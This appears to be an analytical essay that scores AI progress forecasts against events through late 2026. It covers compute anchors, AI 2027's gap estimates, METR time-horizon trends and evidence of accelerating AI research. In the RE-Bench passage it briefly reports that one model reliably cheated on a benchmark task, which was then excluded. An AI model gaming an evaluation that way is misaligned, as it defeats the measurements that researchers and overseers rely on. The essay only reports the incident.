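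By late 2026 even the threefold figure looks low. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this total includes later stages of training as well as the first. Because the disclosure covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more. An increase from GPT-3's training computation to 10^26 operations is about 330-fold, or 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI's data showed computation growing 3.6-fold a year, so better algorithms must explain more of the progress in these models than outsiders had supposed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) had already estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year.

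If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, training with 10^26 operations today equals about 7 × 10^28 at 2020 efficiency, or 1% of Cotra's short neural network anchor. If they have improved sixfold a year, it equals about 5 × 10^30, or two-thirds of that anchor. Nobody knows the rate precisely enough to say whether AI has nearly reached the requirement or is a hundred times short of it.

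The forecast is unresolved, because its median date is still ahead and AI has not yet had an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution. Alexander judges that it came out about twenty years too late by comparing it with newer forecasts, including one with a median of 2043 from a version of the model that Tom Davidson published in 2023. When a reviewer replaced Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's figures in 2025, the date moved to 2030. This shows that the method is sensitive to its inputs, but the change will count as a success for the method only if the new date turns out to be accurate. The inputs can be scored now, and the largest error was in a trend.

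Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates, but he thought a new kind of AI would be the cause. Developers instead kept improving and enlarging the kind they already had.

### Lists of missing abilities

Another kind of requirement is an ability that AI must have before it can match people. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and colleagues set out a roadmap based on child development. They listed areas of competence, such as memory, planning, social interaction and emotion, and proposed seven test scenarios. These included learning unfamiliar video games, going through preschool, and entering a strange house and making a cup of coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested.

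They gave no dates, so their timing can't be scored, but AI's abilities developed in a very different order from a child's. Language models could pass university exams before any robot could reliably make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens they had never seen, though the robots did not always succeed. A planner who expected AI to learn a young child's skills before academic ones would have been badly misled about which jobs it would affect first.

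Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more specific claim about language models in a January 2022 interview. He argued that they would never learn basic facts about the physical world from text, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. GPT-4 correctly answered a question about this example in 2023, so his claim about the table failed within fourteen months.

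LeCun also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then

chance that an answer of n tokens is correct = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 100,000 tokens almost never. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and permanent, but models now correct many of their own mistakes, especially when running a program reveals them. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, which would be nearly impossible if every error ruined the result.

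Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. In 2022 he offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions reliably about a novel, cook competently in any kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description, and translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. He would lose if AI could do three of them.

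The bet has three years left, and it is going badly for him. According to a December 2026 headline beside Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Google DeepMind is using AI to formalise thousands of scientific papers as verifiable code, which is close to his test on proofs. Since 2024, Google's Gemini models have been able to process an entire novel or an hour of video at once. The result of the coding test may depend on how strictly one interprets "bug-free", a standard that human programmers rarely meet. Of the five tests, cooking looks the safest for him.

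Marcus's claim about the missing component is harder to judge. Many current systems use calculators, write and run code, or check proofs with symbolic software, and he can fairly cite these as the combination he recommended. However, the neural network determines when to use these tools and generates their inputs. Nobody had to hand-code the rules of grammar or a catalogue of common sense, as an earlier generation of researchers had tried to do.

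Other abilities did need an extra step. Radar Digital gives figures from Kaplan's post for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's o3, trained heavily this way, scored 149 against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. Enlarging the first stage alone would therefore have been a slow way to improve reasoning. The critics were right that something was missing, but it was another general training method, not a separate reasoning module.

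### Scoring the components

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) turned the list of abilities into a scorecard. It defined AGI as matching the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult, and divided that standard into ten areas worth ten points each, based on a psychological theory of human intelligence.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
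| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score rose by 30 points in 29 months. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in early 2029, but it hides the gaps in individual abilities that the scorecard was designed to show. The score for storing long-term memories was zero both times, so it has no trend to extend. If AGI requires all ten abilities, the total gives little help in predicting when AI will acquire the last one.

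A low score may still overstate the obstacle. Hendrycks and colleagues note that developers compensate for weak memory by giving models very long inputs, and for unreliable recall by letting them search. Many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) also keep written notes and reread them later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as a substitute for the real ability, which is reasonable for comparing AI with a human mind. But a forecast of when AI can do a particular job should depend on whether the substitute is good enough for that job.

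### Benchmarks and gaps

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which supported the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated when AI could become a "superhuman coder". To meet this definition, a company would have to be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each copy would have to do the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

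The forecast started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts had also attempted and been scored on. It used five of the seven tasks, partly because one model reliably cheated on one of the two left out. An S-shaped curve fitted to the best AI scores reached the level of the best humans sometime in 2026. The forecast then defined a series of harder milestones and estimated how many months of progress at the 2024 rate separated each from the one before. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

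| Gap after mastering RE-Bench (median months) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Larger and more complex code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialised skills | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

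Lifland's estimate for complex code shows how they reached such figures. The files an AI had to handle would grow 25-fold, but the amount of code it changed would grow much less, so he treated the step as a fourfold increase in difficulty, or two doublings. At three months per doubling, this would take six months, which he halved to three because nothing else about the task was getting harder.

The steps come one after another, so their lengths add up, and the medians total about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. A simulation drew a length for each step from a wide range, then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up its own development. It also allowed for slower growth in computing after 2028 and for companies having better models in-house than they had released. The median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic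 and 2032 for FutureSearch.

The three sets of estimates are closest for longer tasks, where the forecasters could use a measured trend in time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The estimates differ about sixfold for working without feedback and fivefold for anything the forecasters might have missed, where they had little or no data. The method made the disagreement easy to see but did little to resolve it. FutureSearch's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the method but gives a final median of November 2033.

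*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people have historically been bad at judging what a task requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. Researchers once thought, for example, that a machine would need general intelligence to play master-level chess. A reply posted there accepts the warning but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work than RE-Bench is. The last row of the table was meant to cover this risk, but its allowance of 3 to 15 months is small given that record.

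The longest critique came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. Much of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) concerns a curve that the forecasters also used to estimate the gap for longer tasks. They gave a 40% to 45% chance that progress would accelerate, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time for all later doublings has a fixed limit:

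4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon around the end of 2028, whatever the starting point. One reader changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026. titotal also objected that the forecasters neither explained their choice of 10% nor varied it.

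Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting point that much should also lower the chance of acceleration. He added that the curve mattered much less when the gaps were estimated separately. But he accepted several criticisms, and the team withdrew one of its arguments for acceleration. The team also agreed that leaving RE-Bench out might be better, because its forecast for the benchmark fit poorly with the trend in time horizon.

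Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after comments from another reader. He treated the rate of acceleration as uncertain and modelled the diminishing returns to research more carefully. His median moved 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030, within weeks of publication and without any new evidence about AI, so the date should be treated as very rough.

### How AI 2027 has scored

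As of December 2026, no one has built a superhuman coder, so all these dates are unresolved. The scenario can be partly graded because it described the path month by month. It assumed faster progress than most of its writers thought likely, and placed the milestone in early 2027.

The scenario's own writers have done the grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They estimate that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the pace they described. They count the automation of coding in early 2026 as a success, and Chinese developers were about four months behind the best American models, compared with the six they had written. They got several other things wrong:

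- China had not merged its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026.
- AI was speeding up research less than the scenario described, partly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the start.
- In the survey they had chosen as a measure, the public was paying no more attention to AI than before.
- The leading companies' security was probably weaker than they had expected.

Independent graders might be harsher, since the writers chose which measures to include and how to average them. But progress at 70% of the fast pace they predicted still puts their forecast much closer to events than forecasts that put the same abilities decades away. Lifland also trusted his judgement over his model in April 2025, when he gave an overall median of 2030 rather than the model's 2028, and he now thinks 2030 looks better.

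The team has since stopped adding up gaps. By December 2025 it had a new model that used the trend in time horizon to estimate when AI could replace a company's programmers (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). In 2026 it added an approach it prefers, based on how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, estimates that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from mid-2026, so full automation would arrive in spring 2028.

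## AI forecasts built from trends

When the *AI 2027* team moved from gaps to trends, it joined forecasters who had been extrapolating AI progress for years. Solar power has a price per watt and sequencing has a price per genome, but AI ability has no natural unit. Forecasters therefore have to choose a measure before they can extrapolate a trend, and that choice can change the predicted date by years.

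### What forecasters extrapolate

Most early forecasts used the score on a single benchmark. Scores are easy to collect but hard to extrapolate, because they cannot pass 100% and usually follow an S-curve. Suppose the best score on a test rises from 5% to 12% in six months. If it keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches 40% two years later. If the odds of a correct answer instead keep growing 2.6-fold every six months, as they did in the first six, the score reaches 86%.

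A capability index combines many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, assigns an ability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. New, harder benchmarks can take over when models reach the top of the old ones, so the series does not have to end. The units are arbitrary, though, as with IQ. Progress "twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year, and a point near 150 may not be worth the same as a point near 130.

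Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. It needs no test questions and has no obvious ceiling. But as Kaplan points out, it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, so models with similar losses can differ widely in ability.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. The time horizon measures ability in hours of human work, which makes it easier to compare with a job than an index or a loss is.

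### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on expert estimates instead.
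3. It runs the AI model six times on each task.
4. It fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the time horizon.
6. It plots the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

The curve in step 4 has the form

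chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^k)

where k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and k equal to 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

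METR's first estimates ran from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a doubling every seven months. Progress in 2024 and early 2025 looked faster, with a doubling about every four months, but that segment contained few models. A forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have extended either line:

| Model | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's measurement |
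|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.0 hours | 4.0 hours | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours |

After a year, the trend line doubling every seven months was too low by a factor of more than four. It reaches 12 hours, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, in May 2027, 15 months late. The line doubling every four months reaches 12 hours in June 2026, between three and four months late. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the four-month line's forecast but not the seven-month line's. METR also revised its tasks in January 2026, so the later measurements are not strictly comparable with the starting point.

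An error of 15 months in a forecast one year ahead is similar, relative to the length of the forecast, to Farmer and Lafond's typical errors. For most of 2025 the slow trend line seemed accurate. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* found that the leading models of that year reached each task length only one to three months early.

The same trend lines give estimates of when a model could complete tasks that take a person a working month, about 167 hours. Reaching that length from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes takes 7.6 doublings, which gives August 2029 on the slow line and September 2027 on the fast one. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead moves the dates up to spring 2028 and May 2027, and all four forecasts are still unresolved.

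### Limits at long horizons

In May 2026, when METR added its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using. The suite had too few tasks that the best models could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision, contained 31 long tasks, but people had been timed on only five of them.

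As a result, small choices in the analysis matter more than they used to. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the example of a statistical mistake whose correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6's horizon is much larger. The top of its interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap that would take 14 or 15 months to close if horizons doubled every four months. A forecaster who knew the growth rate exactly could still be off by more than a year because the current horizon is so uncertain.

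METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's strongest professionals worked on the hardest tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

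Equal multiples of human time are also not always equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the two-to-thirty-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from measuring difficulty in human time. This does not explain the faster growth after early 2025, when the best models were already past that range.

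In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). It judged the model "roughly on-trend", partly from information that Anthropic supplied. In November, METR published a new version of its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

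### Plain extrapolation and human judgement

Most of the poor AI forecasts that people often cite as evidence about trend extrapolation were human judgements. The best-known case concerns MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 competition problems. In August 2021, when the best score was 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from professional forecasters. Their median forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022.

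The benchmark was only months old, so those forecasters had no trend over time to extend. Its creators had extrapolated scores from model size, and their forecast was far worse. They calculated that reaching 40% would take about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Minerva reached that score with 5.4 × 10^11. The extrapolation assumed that training data and methods would stay the same, but Google trained Minerva on mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers.

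In a larger test in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on political and economic questions, and 80 specialists to forecast a range of risks and technologies. Four questions about AI later resolved, three on benchmarks and one on a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The median forecast for the gold-medal performance was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among specialists, but AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

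Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened in the eighteen months to October 2026 and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts were closer, and only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, by a small margin. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. One weakness of this ranking is that it covers a single period of very fast progress, which favors anyone inclined to expect it. Company heads also have a financial interest in optimism, and they might have ranked last in a slower period.

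Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 also underestimated progress. He expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but they reached 94% by September. His estimates of what a "continuation of trend" would imply for several abilities by the end of 2026 were also too low. Some of the error therefore came from trend lines that were often too shallow, and not only from people who discounted the trend.

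A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who had since joined METR, combined the two methods. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, more than half the distance from five to 24 on a logarithmic scale. By March she had concluded, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), that even her raised forecast was much too conservative.

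Other adjustments to the trend produced worse forecasts than the trend alone. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had found arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, with perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours, close to the trend of doubling every four months. He estimated the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically.

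Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made the opposite adjustment, fitting an S-curve to METR's data in February 2026 and placing its inflection point, after which yearly gains shrink, in the past. That same month, METR posted the result for Opus 4.6, in the 12-hour range. The leading horizon had grown by about seven hours in two and a half months, more than in the whole preceding period since 2019. METR's objection to such fits is that the left half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in early data produce wildly different ceilings.

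### The break in OpenAI's training loss

Forecasters have the same difficulty telling whether the slope has changed, because a break is easiest to see long after it has happened. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

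This was surprising because the usual scaling laws predict the reverse. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed fraction of the loss that training can still remove. The remaining amount shrinks each time, so if computation grows at a steady rate, each year's improvement should be smaller than the last.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the LessWrong forum, offered a mundane explanation for the break. OpenAI, gw wrote, had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. In March 2026 it finished a model, code-named Spud, that its president described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, the break came from clearing a backlog of research, helped by computing power that the company had not been able to use well.

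By a rough estimate, a backlog could account for most of the break. The loss falls by 0.078 in six months at the new rate of 0.156 a year, and it fell by 0.044 over the two stalled years before that. Averaged over the two and a half years, the fall is 0.049 a year, a little over twice the old rate instead of seven times. Even that may exaggerate the change, since the old rate is an average that includes the stalled years. If the backlog does explain most of the break, a forecaster who extended the 0.156 line would be treating a one-time drop as a trend.

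Two broader measures, ECI and MCI (an index that METR uses), showed no matching jump from their trends at that point. In December METR researchers proposed that models differ in how well they use many output tokens to work through a problem, so a model that predicts text better need not be proportionally better at solving problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, stresses that this is only a hypothesis.

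### Acceleration at Anthropic

METR also tested for a change of slope from inside Anthropic. Its researchers spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen staff and examining data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth in scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis. When models from all developers were included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other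 companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

The cause matters more to a forecaster than the exact figure, since a speed-up produced by AI could lead to further speed-ups. METR's researchers guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident that growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. But most of their reasons for attributing it to AI are not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

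Outsiders can at least check whether the claim is consistent. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers from the doubled pace how much help researchers must be getting. A model's ability depends on the computation used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress and growth in computation has not sped up, algorithmic progress must triple to double the total. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times.

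Researchers also need computers for their experiments, and AI does not supply more of those. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so increasing output two to three times requires labour to speed up four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the required speed-up to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

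Those reports may be unreliable. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. Harder evidence suggests a smaller gain. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold rise in code merged per person implies a more than twofold speed-up.

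In a pilot experiment, METR gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster and randomly assigned each of them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a 1.8-fold speed-up between models released only months apart. However, the experiment covered only one automatically scored task, and research also involves choosing what to work on.

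In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments, the blogger nostalgebraist observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's scores on the public index had begun rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same amount in late 2025 and then also followed a straight line. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit later, which would explain its speedup without any help from AI. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because they were not yet good enough.

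Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also supports this reading. It tested four measures and found that progress accelerated on three of them around the arrival of reasoning models. The exception was an index from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts at unusual coding problems and no outside tools. Developers had not directed much reinforcement learning at that kind of work, so a gain from training methods would probably not show up there.

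Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that the public record is misleading. With public models alone, one can argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule that out. Those scores make a lasting acceleration more likely but do not identify its cause. The slope in 2027 should be steady if the cause is a late benefit from reinforcement learning, and should keep getting steeper if the cause is growing help from AI.

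### When a technology speeds up its own research

AI progress may speed up as systems improve, because better systems could help engineers design the next ones. Cheaper solar modules did little to help engineers design later modules, so the rate of progress in solar did not depend on the level already reached. A straight trend line, even on a logarithmic scale, assumes a constant rate, so it will give dates that are too late if each gain in AI ability raises the rate.

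Suppose a milestone needs as much progress as AI made in six years at its old pace, and progress is now twice as fast. The milestone is three years away if the current pace holds, less if progress speeds up further, and more if it slows.

| What happens to the pace | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|
| It returns to the old rate now | 6 years |
| It stays doubled for one year, then returns to the old rate | 5 years |
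| It stays doubled | 3 years |
| It doubles again after every two old-pace years of progress | 1 year 9 months |

In the last case, the first two years' worth of progress at the old pace takes one year, the next two years' worth takes six months, and the final two years' worth takes three months. If feedback stayed that strong, progress would approach infinity within two years, so something must eventually weaken it. Experiments still take time on scarce computers, and ideas still get harder to find. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

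All four rows fit a year of doubled progress equally well. A forecaster who fits only the fast segment gets the third row, which is too slow if AI is driving the change and too fast if a new training method produced a temporary surge. In genome sequencing, extending the slow years and extending the steep years both gave badly wrong dates.

Published forecasts for the automation of AI research and development moved several years earlier within nine months as the trend steepened. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model to forecast 99% automation in about 2032. In November, Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extended Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027, though he and Kwa may define automation differently. Experienced forecasters had not expected the trend to steepen. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by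 only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### Does a trend in scores date anything real?

Even a correct extrapolation of AI scores predicts only when AI will reach a given score. Companies care about when AI can do a job, and several kinds of evidence suggest that this comes later than the score.

METR chose tasks that a computer can score, and gave them to people with no background knowledge of the project. A task it rates at two hours is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. Its researchers found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. According to notes on METR's website, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of real programming problems.

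The gap had not closed by late 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

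The most direct comparison is in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on the length of task that AI completes in their own research. At an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

How much a gap between benchmarks and real work shifts a forecast date depends on whether the gap is stable. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI improves at the same rate in real work as on benchmarks, it reaches any given horizon in real work 20 months later if the horizon doubles every four months, or 35 months later if it doubles every seven. That delay is long but predictable, so a forecaster can add it to the date. METR's work on other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels, which is consistent with a stable gap.

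Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks implied. If he is right, the horizon for real work grows at its own rate, and adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend would not correct the forecast. But his comparison covers only four months, and its benchmark figures were converted from an index, at task lengths where METR distrusts even its direct measurements.

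AI companies' revenue, like benchmark scores, has risen faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Revenue totals depend on how companies count sales through partners, and customers may pay for help with a job long before AI can do it alone. Still, people were finding real uses for AI faster than expected.

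AI's effect on working programmers has become harder to measure since METR's 2025 trial. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that people now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how much they got done. A trend in real work would be a better basis for dating real-world milestones. OpenAI's internal horizons could provide one if the company keeps publishing them, but as of late 2026 they cover too few months to fit a separate trend line.
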